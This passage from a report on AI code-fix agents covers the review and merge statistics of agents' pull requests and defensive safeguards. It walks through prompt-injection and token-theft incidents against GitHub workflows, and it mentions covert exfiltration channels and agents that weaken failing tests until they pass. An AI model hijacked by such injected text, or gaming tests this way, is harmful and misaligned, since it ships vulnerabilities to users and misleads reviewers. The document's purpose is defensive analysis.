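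The same list would have allowed the false approval, because the approval was only a comment. That comment would have been dangerous if a fix agent or an automatic merge had been waiting for the reviewer's verdict. The restriction was enough because, as far as Sharma's account shows, nothing later in the pipeline acted on the comment.

Two refusals are weak evidence that the reviewer is reliable. A reviewer that missed 30% of such attacks would still catch two independent ones about half the time (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). These attempts were also fairly easy to spot, because the new file contained instructions for a reviewer to edit and commit. An instruction to overlook one kind of unsafe file name, in a project like the upload library, would look much more like a genuine policy.

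Sharma could follow Claude's reasoning because the run's public summary page showed it, even though the project had left detailed logging off. Meged used a similar reporting feature to extract secrets from Claude Code Action.

### Snowflake and the disputed Copilot fix

Snowflake, a data storage company, has a public repository for the software that connects Microsoft .NET programs to its service. One workflow there copied each new GitHub issue into Jira, the company's internal work tracker. On 18 June 2026, Snowflake merged a pull request that changed how this workflow handled the issue's title.

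The old version of Snowflake's workflow passed the title through an environment variable, which kept the shell from running it as a command. That was enough because no model read the title. The same precaution hadn't been enough for Google's issue-sorting workflow. Snowflake's new version inserted the title directly into a shell script and tried to clean it there. The cleaning came too late because GitHub inserts the title before the shell starts, so a carefully written title could close the quotation marks early and add a command.

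A condition at the top of the workflow appeared to restrict who could trigger it but let everyone through. It compared the author of a pull request with the name of one bot. The workflow ran on issues, which have no pull request author, so the check always passed.

Wiz's Red Agent, an AI tool that searches for vulnerabilities, found the flaw on 23 June while working within Snowflake's disclosure programme. Its first attempt produced a syntax error, and its second returned a Jira token with read access to projects on engineering, security compliance and reported vulnerabilities. Snowflake repaired the workflow the same day and replaced the token on 24 June. Snowflake says its audit logs show that only Wiz had used the access, and Wiz says it deleted the data.

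Two months later, Nagli (2026), in *Wiz Red Agent Finds Its Way Into Snowflake's Internal Jira*, blamed the flaw on GitHub's Copilot Autofix, which the merged commit listed as a co-author. The claim was incorrect and stood for about eight hours. If it had been correct, the flaw would have been a rare public example of an automated fix opening a serious hole without an attacker steering it.

The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw* (2026) explains how Wiz went wrong. Snowflake had squashed the pull request, combining its commits into one when merging, and the combined commit kept the name of every co-author. The Hacker News looked at the original commits and found that Copilot had changed a different file. The unsafe lines were in a commit from 25 August 2025, almost ten months before the merge, and GitHub attributed that commit to a Snowflake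 engineer.

Wiz updated its post that evening to say it was unclear whether AI had assisted with the change. Ami Luttwak, Wiz's chief technology officer, said in ITPro's *Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw* (2026) that Copilot hadn't created the vulnerable lines. The engineer may have used another AI tool in 2025, but nobody has published evidence of that.

### Whether an automated check missed the flaw

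Wiz and GitHub still disagree about the review. Wiz says in its updated post that Copilot checked the pull request and found nothing wrong. GitHub says that Copilot Autofix neither wrote nor reviewed the contributions that led to the flaw. The Next Web concludes that the two accounts can't both be true and that only GitHub has the logs to settle the dispute.

Luttwak told ITPro that GitHub Advanced Security, GitHub's set of scanning tools, examined the vulnerable lines and missed the problem. If the scanner raised no alert about those lines, Autofix would have had nothing to repair, and each company would be partly right. Luttwak calls the scanner an AI tool, which CodeQL isn't, and he doesn't say which scanner he means.

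Nagli doesn't say which person approved the pull request, how long they spent reviewing it, or whether they looked at the workflow file. A reviewer may have assumed the change was safe because Autofix had taken part, or may not have noticed Autofix's name. GitHub had warned about this exact pattern in July 2025, a month before the engineer wrote the lines.

It is also not entirely clear how independently Red Agent worked. Nagli says it worked without human intervention and describes how it corrected its own failed attempt, but in the same post he writes that "we crafted" the issue title. The exploit itself isn't in doubt, since Snowflake confirmed the report and fixed the flaw.

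### Where a person could have stopped each incident

The attacks on Cline and Trivy bypassed human review of pull requests, which vendors often describe as the final safeguard. At Cline, an attacker used a token to publish outside the release workflow, and at Trivy, an attacker used one to push straight to the repository.

| Incident | What people saw beforehand | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
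| Cline | Khan's reports, but not the text that may have reached Claude | An issue agent without shell access, a release job without the shared cache, or revoking the right token |
| Trivy and awesome-go | Public pull requests, but the workflows ran without waiting for anyone | Keeping the project's credentials away from contributors' code |
| ambient-code/platform | Claude's warning in the review | It failed, though reading CLAUDE.md from the main branch would have prevented the attempt |
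| Snowflake | A pull request that somebody merged | Leaving the title in an environment variable, or a trigger gate that worked |

At Cline, removing the shell access or the cache would have helped only until the token left the project. After that, only revoking the token could stop a release. Cline had more than a week to do so correctly, while Trivy had 19 minutes. Datadog's maintainers responded quickly to the attack on their project, repairing their workflows within nine hours, but that would have been far too slow for Trivy.

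Snowflake is the only case in which a reviewer definitely could have read the harmful lines before they took effect. It is also the only one in which no attacker had to hide anything. The change looked like routine maintenance and included a cleaning step, so a reviewer who didn't know when GitHub inserts the title could easily have thought it was careful work.

### What published incidents leave out

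All three incidents became public because an outsider was watching. Khan had been checking Cline's workflow runs for signs of an attack, hackerbot-claw worked in public repositories under a conspicuous name, and Wiz publishes what its agent finds. A similar attack on a company's private repository would leave no trace that an outsider could find. Neither these accounts nor the researchers' demonstrations can therefore be used to estimate how often such attacks happen.

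Mistakes by fix agents are probably even harder to find than attacks. If a fix agent breaks a feature of the upload library and a maintainer reverts the change the next morning, the only record may be an ordinary bug report. Nobody has a reason to write a post-mortem, and a squashed commit may not show which lines the agent wrote.

Evidence can also disappear during incident response. When Sharma first looked into Trivy, Aqua had taken the repository and its workflow history offline, so he had to work from a cached search result. In the Snowflake case, the audit logs and the Jira account's permissions remain private, so the public knows the extent of the exposure only from statements by Snowflake and Wiz.

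People who later look up an incident may not find the corrections. SC Media (2026) repeated Wiz's original account, which traced the flaw to a commit co-authored by Copilot. The same article reports that the security company GitGuardian found that commits co-authored by Claude Code leaked secrets at about twice the usual rate. If GitGuardian identified those commits by their co-author lines, squashed commits could lead to the same mistake, since a person may have added the secret.

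The OECD keeps a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry, *AI Agent Exploits Vulnerability Missed by GitHub Copilot in Snowflake Repository* (2026), says that Copilot Autofix failed to detect the flaw, which is the part GitHub disputes. The summary is labelled as AI-written. The AI Incident Database (2026) is more cautious about the Cline case, listing Claude Code and several other systems as allegedly implicated. It links to five reports, but one is Khan's own post, and any articles that retell his findings aren't independent evidence of how the token was taken.

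## How automated fixes are reviewed and merged in practice

GitHub records who commented on, approved or merged a change, but not whether anyone read the code. For most pull requests, as for the flawed Snowflake change, it is therefore unclear how closely anyone reviewed the code. Researchers have used GitHub's records to estimate how much checking agents' changes receive.

### Who reviews agents' pull requests

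Most of the studies use AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests that coding agents opened on GitHub. Its most detailed part covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars. These pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 and come from OpenAI's Codex (21,799), Copilot (4,970), Devin (4,827), Cursor (1,541) and Claude Code (459).

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, sorted these pull requests by who had reviewed them. They found no recorded review on 61.4%, reviews only from AI agents on 22.7%, and some human participation on 15.9%. The set includes pull requests that nobody merged, so 61.4% isn't the share of merges without a review. The researchers also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even though someone may have read and approved it silently.

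People don't seem to neglect agents' pull requests more than other people's. In projects with pull requests from both, Duma and colleagues found human participation on 30.1% of those from agents and 30.8% of those from people. The much lower figure for the whole dataset may partly reflect a few unusual projects. Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* that 22 projects account for half of the pull requests, and one of them for 8,913.

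The comments themselves differed more. On agents' pull requests, 26% of human comments were commands to an agent, such as a request to fix a style error, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. Such a command doesn't assess the code, though the person giving it may have read the code carefully. The researchers put most other human comments in a single category, which includes detailed criticism as well as "thanks" and "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me").

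*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) looks at whether a second person took part. The last row of this table is 100% minus the published figures.

| People who reviewed the change | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Only the pull request's author, with or without a bot | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |
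| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |

For an agent's pull request, the "author" in the first row is the person who started the agent. That person's review is independent if the agent is seen as having written the code, but if the agent is seen as only a tool, they are reviewing their own work. A maintainer who asked for a path check in the upload library knows what the check should do, but may have given the agent a mistaken idea of the bug.

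Visible human involvement varies considerably between agents. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), researchers read 364 merged pull requests. Reviewers had asked for changes or added their own commits in 29 of 49 from Copilot, 25 of 107 from Devin, 1 of 33 from Cursor and 1 of 167 from Codex. Overall, 79.1% had neither, but a reviewer who read the code and found nothing to change would also leave no such trace.

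The difference may partly reflect how people use each agent. Copilot often works from an issue that people have already discussed, whereas developers call Codex directly and may read its code before it becomes a pull request. The difference also affects other statistics. *Not All Agents Are Equal* had review records for 51.2% of Copilot's pull requests but only 5.4% of Codex's, so its average of 3.6 human reviews for Copilot probably covers only about half of Copilot's pull requests.

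When people do review AI-written code, they may put more effort into it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites another study in which nearly half of the merged Claude Code pull requests had first needed human revision.

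### Security changes

Siddiq and colleagues identified 1,293 security-related pull requests by agents in AIDev, using a keyword search and then checking each match by hand. Maintainers merged 61.5% of the 1,130 that had closed, compared with 77.3% of agents' other pull requests. The median time to close was 3.9 hours for security-related pull requests and about seven minutes for the rest.

| Agent | Security changes merged | Other changes merged | Median time to close a security change |
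|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 4 minutes |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.1 hours |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.1 hours |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.8 hours |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.3 hours |

The researchers interpret the lower merge rate and longer wait as signs of closer scrutiny, but their own comparison by size accounts for much of the difference. Among pull requests with descriptions of up to 69 words, maintainers merged about 86% of the security changes and 84% of the others. A gap appeared only among those with longer descriptions, at 53.4% against 60.2%. Three quarters of the security changes had long descriptions, compared with 29% of the others, and this pulled down their overall merge rate. (Description length is only a rough measure of how much code a change contains.)

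The time to close also includes the time a pull request spends waiting for attention. Security changes received 2.5 comments on average, compared with 1.0 for other changes, but the researchers don't say whether they separated people's comments from bots' comments. Duma and colleagues found that agents wrote 72% of the review comments on agents' pull requests.

Maintainers merged 79.2% of security changes written by people and 61.5% of those written by agents. However, the people's changes came from 198 projects and the agents' from 520, and the comparison doesn't adjust for size. Repairs to specific vulnerabilities, the category closest to a fix agent's work, had the lowest merge rate, at 53.9%.

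A project may reject a fix for reasons other than its quality. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) examined 8,106 fixes by agents, including fixes for ordinary bugs. The unmerged fixes often had failing tests or were incomplete, but some were rejected because of timing or the way the project worked.

### Why a merge does not prove a sound fix

If reviewers reliably caught insecure code, merged changes should contain fewer security problems than rejected ones. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026) provide data to test this in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*. They selected 675 security-related pull requests from the same part of AIDev using different keywords, confirmed the matches with a language model, and ran Semgrep, a static analysis tool, on each project's code before and after the change.

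Of the 675, 104 (15.4%) added at least one new alert, even though most of these changes were meant to improve security. Adding up the study's results for each agent shows that 51 of 354 merged changes (14.4%) and 29 of 219 rejected ones (13.2%) added a new alert. By this measure, the changes maintainers merged were about as likely to add an alert as the ones they rejected. Unsafe file paths, the same problem found in the upload library, were the most common finding in the merged changes from Copilot, Devin and Codex.

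Semgrep's alerts aren't confirmed vulnerabilities, and the maintainers may have merged some changes because they recognised an alert as harmless. The scan also misses fixes that leave the original flaw open without adding a new pattern.

Rabbi and colleagues also tested which features of a pull request predicted a merge. Pull requests had a much better chance if the requester had a record of successful ones, or if the project merged most of what it received. Those that included tests had about half the odds of being merged. A merge may therefore reflect who asked for the change and how the project works more than it reflects the code.

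*The Quiet Contributions* (2026) reports a similar result for agents' "silent" pull requests, which have no discussion. Their effect on security made no difference to whether projects accepted them. The study found no net change in the number of vulnerabilities for 98.5% of these pull requests, but that figure would include any that fixed one flaw and added another.

If a maintainer of the upload library merged a fix that left the archive route open, an AIDev study would still count it as a merged security fix.

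### A company that doubled its output

AIDev covers public projects, and a company with paid reviewers might check changes more consistently. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one such company, which it doesn't name, from January 2024 to April 2026.

In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025 (a 2.09-fold increase), and the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The researchers' more conservative estimate is that AI itself accounted for a 1.46-fold increase.

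| Type of review | Share of pull requests before | Share by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The share that people approved without comment stayed at about half. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times the earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

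The percentages hide how much the absolute numbers changed. Out of every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026, those 100 had become 310, and the number without human review was

310 × 0.32 = 99,

or roughly nine times as many. Reviews with comments also increased, from about 39 to 65. People were reviewing more code than before, but it was a smaller part of what the company produced.

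Near the end of the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Overall waiting times fell, but the slowest pull requests that received human review comments still took longer than they had before the increase. The researchers conclude that the company kept up by routing work around human reviewers.

### What flat revert rates can show

Despite these changes, the company's merge rate fell only slightly, from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that were reverts stayed about the same or declined a little. A revert undoes an earlier change, usually because someone has noticed a problem with it, so the lack of an increase in reverts is reasonable evidence that the extra code didn't cause a sudden increase in obvious breakage.

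He and colleagues also looked for repairs that don't undo the whole change. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the week after an AI-labelled pull request than in the week after other pull requests. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so they seem to have been busier in general. The researchers couldn't tell whether a bug fix touched the same code as the earlier change.

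Reverts are much weaker evidence about security. The ghost branch in the upload library works correctly for every ordinary visitor, so nobody has a reason to revert it. It could stay in the code for months, and whoever found it might write a new fix instead of reverting the old change. If a company merges 1,000 changes a month and reverts 20, its revert rate is 2%, and it would still be 2% if weaker review let in five more hidden vulnerabilities.

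The number of problems can also grow while the rate stays flat. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose to 1.4 times their earlier level, while all pull requests rose to 1.8 times. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance costs, and claim only to have found no sudden drop in quality. The company had many new repositories and unlimited budgets for AI tools, so it may not be typical.

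### Vendors' merge and fix rates

Few outside studies measure a particular company's automated fixes, so some of the available figures come from the vendors themselves. Cursor said in February 2026 that over 35% of Bugbot Autofix changes "are merged into the base PR". The base PR is the pull request that Bugbot was reviewing, and the project might still reject it before it reaches the shared code. Cursor doesn't say whether the figure includes fixes that the agent pushed directly with no interaction. It also doesn't say why the rest weren't merged. They could have been wrong, unnecessary or ignored.

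In Help Net Security's *GitHub Agentic Autofix*, Oliveira, a GitHub vice president, says that customers fixed old security alerts at four times the rate of a human-only baseline. Those customers used the previous version of Autofix, which only made suggestions, so the result doesn't measure the current agent.

Oliveira doesn't give the underlying rates. A fourfold increase could be from 5% of alerts to 20%, or from 20% to 80%. He also doesn't say how GitHub chose the baseline, and customers who adopted Autofix may already have been more interested in clearing their alerts.

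An alert may be closed without the flaw being fixed. When Help Net Security asked which measure he would trust, Oliveira said he would look at whether high-risk exposure in the codebase falls over time and whether fewer vulnerabilities reach production. He also wants to separate verified fixes from alerts that someone has suppressed or reclassified. These measures are better than counting closed alerts, but he gives no figures for them.

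### When Copilot's approval counts

In *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, GitHub announced on 1 September 2026 that administrators can authorise Copilot to submit formal approvals that count toward those a project requires before merging. Previously, Copilot could comment on a pull request but couldn't supply a required approval. Every Copilot review now also includes an assessment of whether the pull request is ready, but this assessment doesn't count toward the requirement.

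The feature launched as a public preview and was off by default. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere or let its organisations decide, and an organisation can do the same for its repositories. A repository's administrators can also choose which file paths Copilot may approve. If someone pushes new commits after Copilot has approved a change, GitHub dismisses the approval, and a user can request another review.

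Suppose a visitor crashes the upload library's website, Seer diagnoses the error, and Cursor's agent opens a pull request with a fix. Copilot reviews the change, and the tests pass. The project merges pull requests automatically once they meet its requirements, so whether a person has to act depends on the settings.

| Approvals required | What Copilot may approve | Must a person act before the merge? |
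|---|---|---|
| One | Nothing (the default) | Yes, someone has to approve, but can do so without reading the code |
| One | Documentation and tests | Yes, because the fix changes the upload code |
| One | All files | No |
| Two | All files | Yes, unless another bot supplies the second approval |
| None | Any setting | No |

If a repository requires only one approval and Copilot can approve changes to any file, a crash triggered by a visitor can lead to a published release without anyone looking at the fix. People allowed this through the settings they chose before the crash. Cognition's Autoapprover could serve as a second bot for customers who have it. The scenario in the last row was possible before Copilot could approve anything.

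The dismissal rule stops a fix agent from getting an approval and then adding different code, because new commits need another approval. This also interrupts the chain, but a project that automates the request for a new review removes that pause. The rule itself doesn't require a person to be involved.

Limiting Copilot's approvals by file path is useful but imprecise. If Copilot may approve changes to test files, it could accept one that weakens the test for unsafe names. A maintainer who later reviews a fix to the upload code might then trust the passing tests too much. The announcement also doesn't say whether Copilot may approve pull requests from its own coding agent, which may miss the same problems.

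### Who answers for a bad fix

Help Net Security asked Oliveira whose incident it is if a fix closes one vulnerability and opens another. He replied that GitHub is responsible for the quality of its suggestions, while customers decide what to merge. He didn't say what GitHub would owe the customer.

This division makes sense if the customer can realistically judge each fix. The maintainers of the upload library know which routes accept files and which customers use unusual names, while GitHub may not. Many open-source projects treat contributors similarly. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that their policies generally permit AI assistance but require disclosure, human involvement and accountability.

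The objection is that a large volume of fixes turns the customer's decision into a formality. The interviewer asked about an agent that opens 2,000 pull requests overnight. One person reviewing them at ten minutes each would need 333 hours, or more than eight working weeks. The company that He and colleagues studied had a smaller increase in volume, and its reviewers still responded mostly by approving more changes without comment.

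Vendors recognise the problem too. When Cognition introduced Devin Review in January 2026, it claimed that code review had replaced code generation as the bottleneck. It describes a "Lazy LGTM problem", in which people approve large changes because reading them is too hard. Cognition sells a product for this problem and so has an interest in making it sound serious, but the records from He and colleagues support the general point.

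Oliveira replies that "the agent doesn't have to dump 2,000 PRs." GitHub groups fixes into campaigns, and the customer sets the pace. He advises security teams to check old alerts and remove duplicates first, then prioritize flaws that attackers are exploiting, that are reachable in the running application, or that affect important systems. Each fix should come with an explanation of the risk and evidence that it removes the weakness without breaking anything. A team should expand the process only when it has reduced high-risk exposure without causing too many new faults.

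Pacing is a good way to handle large numbers of pull requests, provided the customer sticks to it. A team that can review 20 fixes a week would need almost two years for 2,000, so much of the backlog has to be eliminated by removing duplicates and low-risk alerts. Pacing also leaves real vulnerabilities open while their fixes wait. Batching helps when many fixes follow the same pattern and a reviewer can check the pattern once. Batching unrelated fixes produces one large change with just as much code to read, and Cognition expects people to stop reading changes that large.

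Batching and pacing do not apply when Copilot gives the only required approval. GitHub can then provide the scanner, the fix and the review, while the customer has decided only that Copilot may approve changes to certain files. The customer had to turn this on, but accepting a whole category of future fixes without seeing any of them is a weaker basis for responsibility than deciding on a particular change.

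Assigning responsibility after a failure also requires knowing who wrote the code. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searches the commits behind GitHub's security advisories for traces of coding agents, but treats the matches as unverified candidates. The false attribution in the Snowflake case shows why that caution is necessary. The opposite mistake is possible when Devin opens a pull request under a customer's name, because its code may be attributed to the customer.

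## Safeguards that limit the damage

A maintainer who can't read every automated fix can still limit what the agents read, what they can change and how far a bad change spreads. The broadest official advice is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. Other advice comes from the *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and *Balancing speed and safety* by AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Most of this advice is expert judgement, but experiments and incidents support some of it.

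### Separating the reader from the writer

The agent that reads strangers' text shouldn't also change the code. In the upload library, a reading agent would receive the issue but have no shell access or write permission. It would produce a short result for an ordinary program to check, and the fix agent would see nothing else from the issue.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They recommend designing systems so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action, even if it fools the model. In their "dual LLM" pattern, a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools, and a privileged model has tools but never sees the text. When the privileged model needs a value from the text, it uses a placeholder,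 which an ordinary program later replaces with the real value. For example, the fix agent could write a test containing "$NAME", and the program running the test would insert the file name that caused the crash.

Microsoft recommends the "Agents Rule of Two", which says an AI workflow should do at most two of these three things: process untrusted input, have access to secrets or sensitive systems, and change things and communicate with the outside. Cline's issue workflow did all three. The rule is most useful when a maintainer applies it to the whole chain. An agent that only reads untrusted input would pass, and so would a fix agent that only has access to secrets and can make changes and communicate with the outside. But if the reading agent sends free text to the fix agent, the chain does all three.

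### A handoff record and its leaks

A structured record gives an attacker much less room than free text. The upload library's reading agent might send this one:

```
source:      outsider             (filled in by a program)
issue:       214                  (filled in by a program)
problem:     missing path check   (one of 8 categories)
file:        upload/save          (one of 50 existing files)
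route:       web form             (web form, archive or unknown)
reproduced:  yes                  (yes or no)
```

A program takes the first two values from GitHub and rejects the record if any of the agent's four values isn't on the project's lists. The agent can therefore choose among only

8 × 50 × 3 × 2 = 2,400

messages. None of them can ask the fix agent to save marked file names unchanged, because the record has no field for such a request.

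Two of the earlier experiments support parts of this design. Removing free-form messages blocked the attack in *AECP*, and storing the sender in a separate field blocked the attack in Dabirsiaghi's tests.

A valid record can still contain false information. An outsider might persuade the reading agent to name the wrong file, and the fix agent would then edit working code. A program can catch some of these errors by trying to reproduce the bug instead of accepting the agent's "yes". If the reading agent held a secret, it could also leak about 11 bits of it per record through the values it chose.

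The fix agent may also get text from outside the record. It could look up issue 214 with its own tools, or find a file that the reading agent left in a shared folder, as happened in OpenAI's issue-labeling workflow. A "notes" field would let free text back in. Where some text is unavoidable, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest strict limits, such as 30 characters for a function name. They judge that an injection is unlikely to work within such limits, but they give no measured rate.

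Correct guidance helped the models in 1Password's study, but a short record would leave out much of it. Records therefore suit recurring kinds of bug. For an unusual bug, a maintainer may have to read the issue and write the instructions.

GitHub uses a similar separation for an agent's output. Its *Security Architecture* describes agentic workflows in which the agent can read the repository but can't write to it. The agent records the changes it requests in a file, and a separate job with narrow write permissions applies them after checks. A project can choose which operations to allow and cap their number, for example at three pull requests per run. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification*, a working draft dated 1 October 2026, sets rules for these requests.

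This safeguard prevents a hijacked agent from pushing a commit directly. But the proposed patch is still free-form code, so a valid request could contain the ghost branch. GitHub also warns that custom steps and integrations need a separate review.

### Narrow tokens and hidden keys

The fix agent's credentials largely determine how much damage it can do while it works. OWASP recommends credentials that cover only the current task and expire soon afterwards. Microsoft adds that each workflow should have its own key, so that a team can notice unusual use and revoke one key without stopping everything else. The main drawback is that the team has more credentials to create and track.

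Incidents support narrow token permissions more clearly than short token lifetimes. The token stolen at awesome-go covered one repository, while the one stolen at Trivy allowed much more damage. The Trivy attacker used the token within 19 minutes, so a token that expired after an hour would still have worked, but one without permission to push to the main branch would not have.

Keeping secrets away from the agent entirely is safer still. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the company keeps even the model's own key in a separate container, a closed-off environment for a program. The agent sends its requests to a proxy in that container, which passes them on to the model's provider with the key. Microsoft's attack on Claude Code shows why this is better than removing secrets from only some of the agent's tools, since one overlooked tool could still read the key.

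The proxy hides the key but may not stop its misuse. GitHub cautions that the proxy doesn't authenticate the code inside the agent's container, so a hijacked agent could presumably still run up a bill. The arrangement also makes some fixes harder to test. If a bug appears only with a live database, the project needs a test copy or a separate job with access to the password.

### The sandbox and its network

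A sandbox limits which files the agent can reach and which sites it can contact. GitHub routes the agent's web traffic through a firewall that permits only listed sites. GitHub also mounts much of the machine's file system as read-only and hides selected folders.

Coding agents need compilers, packages and scripts, and GitHub acknowledges that many of them break in a simple container. Each package source a project adds to its list of approved sites is another possible route for sending data out. Meged's attack through public download counters used only approved sites, and GitHub excludes such covert channels from its security model. The list therefore works best if the agent has no secrets to send.

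The measured evidence that sandboxing limits damage is indirect. The attacks by Fu and colleagues succeeded less often in Claude Code than in a bare research program, but Claude Code has other protections besides its sandbox, and the comparison doesn't separate their effects.

The code also leaves the sandbox when the agent finishes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can write a dangerous web request into the program instead of sending it, and the program then sends it when someone tests or installs the software. The job that tests an agent's branch therefore needs its own sandbox, without access to the project's secrets.

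### Files the agent must not change

The standing instructions in AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, workflow files, and build and installation scripts control later runs. If a hijacked agent changes one of these files, the attack can continue after the original issue is closed.

OWASP advises projects to treat instruction files as security-critical. In *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain*, Gumbley and Ryan recommend vetting them as carefully as outside packages. A project can make the files read-only in the sandbox, load them from the main branch and reject any automated patch that changes them. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* describes a default that keeps agentic workflows from running on pull requests from forks, which may contain a stranger's version of these files.

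Rehberger and Meged demonstrated the danger with their attacks, and hackerbot-claw attempted the same kind of attack on a real project. Preventing the agent from editing workflows blocks few legitimate fixes. A fix for a path check, for example, rarely needs to change a workflow, and a person can make the edit when the workflow itself is broken.

### A reviewer with different blind spots

AWS advises against having an agent review code it wrote. Reviewing in a fresh session reduces the tendency to confirm earlier work, but two sessions of the same model can miss the same problems. AWS therefore recommends using a different model for the review where practical.

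GitHub's agentic workflows fall short of this by default. GitHub's *Threat Detection* describes an automatic check for injections, leaked secrets and malicious code before any change takes effect. A separate agent runs this check, but it uses the same AI engine as the agent that wrote the change unless the project configures a different one. It also receives the original workflow context, which helps it judge whether a change belongs to the task. If that context includes the stranger's issue, the reviewer reads the same plausible justification for the weakness that the fix agent read.

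An AI reviewer catches some attacks, but SWEADV's judges missed so many that sensitive code shouldn't depend on an AI reviewer's approval alone. Projects can supplement GitHub's check with scanners such as Semgrep, which at least fail in different ways from a language model.

Human approval should depend on which files a change touches. On GitHub, a CODEOWNERS file names the people who must approve changes to particular paths. The upload library could require a security specialist to approve changes to its path checks but let any maintainer approve changes to its documentation. OWASP warns that reviewers tend to look for the change they asked for and overlook edits elsewhere, so an automated check should flag edits to unexpected files.

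The main drawback of human review is the time it takes, and the evidence that it works is weaker than its reputation suggests. None of the experiments with malicious bug reports tested maintainers during their normal work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a confirmation prompt would catch a well-hidden weakness.

### Approvals, tests and rounds

An approval should expire when the code changes. Jha's attack on Claude Code Action relied on a later addition that counted as approved. GitHub already dismisses Copilot's approval after a new push, and a project can apply the same rule to human approvals. Each extra push then requires another review, so it makes sense to ask a person for approval only after the review-and-fix loop has finished.

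The pipeline also needs to rerun the original exploit, several variants of it, and the regression tests on the final version. The fix agent shouldn't control those tests. OWASP describes agents that delete failing tests or weaken them until they pass. In the upload library, for example, a test might require that a file end up at one exact path. An agent could change the test to require only that the file end up somewhere, and an unsafe name would then pass.

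A project can prevent this by running the tests from the main branch and flagging any pull request that removes or weakens one. Some legitimate fixes change the expected behaviour, so a person will have to check some false alarms. Even with good tests, fixes still need review, as Team Atlanta's results show.

AWS suggests that the specification for a bug fix should list the behaviour that must not change. In SCAFFOLD-CEGIS, a similar list combined with other checks reduced hidden damage. Capping the number of rounds also limits this gradual damage, though it will sometimes stop a loop that was about to succeed.

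### Separate release jobs

Publishing credentials should be in a job that no agent can influence. A separate token isn't enough, because Cline's attacker probably crossed from one workflow to the other through the shared cache. After the incident, Cline stopped using GitHub's cache in any workflow that handles publishing credentials, according to Rizwan. Its releases now take longer because they have to download their packages again, but a project publishes far less often than it runs tests.

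Cline also removed its AI issue workflows. It says any future ones will be read-only and have no shell. Rizwan compares the old setup to giving every GitHub user shell access.

Publishing credentials can also be short-lived. A workflow proves its identity to the package registry and receives permission for a single release, so there is no permanent token to steal. But if an attacker's code is already running in the release job, it can publish during that run, so the job still needs a clean cache.

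### Records of who changed what

A project needs to know which agent made a change so that it can find that agent's other changes after a failure. The six agencies recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic identity and keeping a registry of approved agents. OWASP recommends recording which developer approved each change and which AI tool and model version produced it.

A useful record for a fix would list the agent, its model version, the person or event that started it, the exact commit and the approver. The pipeline should sign the record, since a hijacked agent could write a false one. The agencies similarly advise keeping agents from writing to their own logs. With such records, Wiz could have checked whether Copilot wrote the unsafe lines in Snowflake's workflow, rather than relying on a squashed commit. Devin opens pull requests under a person's name, which would make the record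 wrong from the start.

Signing doesn't make code safe. If altered packages had entered Cline's release job through the cache, the harmful release could still have carried a signed record with the correct workflow and commit. Signing also gives no protection if users and registries accept unsigned versions. In *Supply Chain Attack Targeting Cline Installs OpenClaw*, Plate (2026) infers from the package's metadata that the attacker used a long-lived token to bypass the trusted publishing process Cline had already set up.

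The costs are key management and storage. The agencies note that agents' logs can be long and repetitive, which makes them hard to search.

### Staged release, revert and rotation

In a staged release, a few users receive a new version before everyone else. Suppose websites that volunteer for early versions of the upload library handle 500 uploads in a day. If a bad fix rejects 1% of uploads, the chance of at least one failure that day is

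1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.99,

or 99%. If it rejects only one upload in 10,000, the chance is about 5%. A security hole that affects no ordinary visitor will probably not show up at all.

The delay is harmful when the fix closes a flaw that attackers are already using, because most users stay exposed during the trial. AWS adds a second human approval after integration testing and before production, which also delays the fix.

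After a revert, websites that have installed the bad version keep it until they update. Reverting a partial security fix can also reopen the hole it closed. If a fix secured the upload library's web form but left the archive route open, the maintainers should add the missing check rather than revert the fix. The agencies recommend that organisations also be able to return an agent to an earlier version, which matters if the bad fix came from a new model or a changed instruction file.

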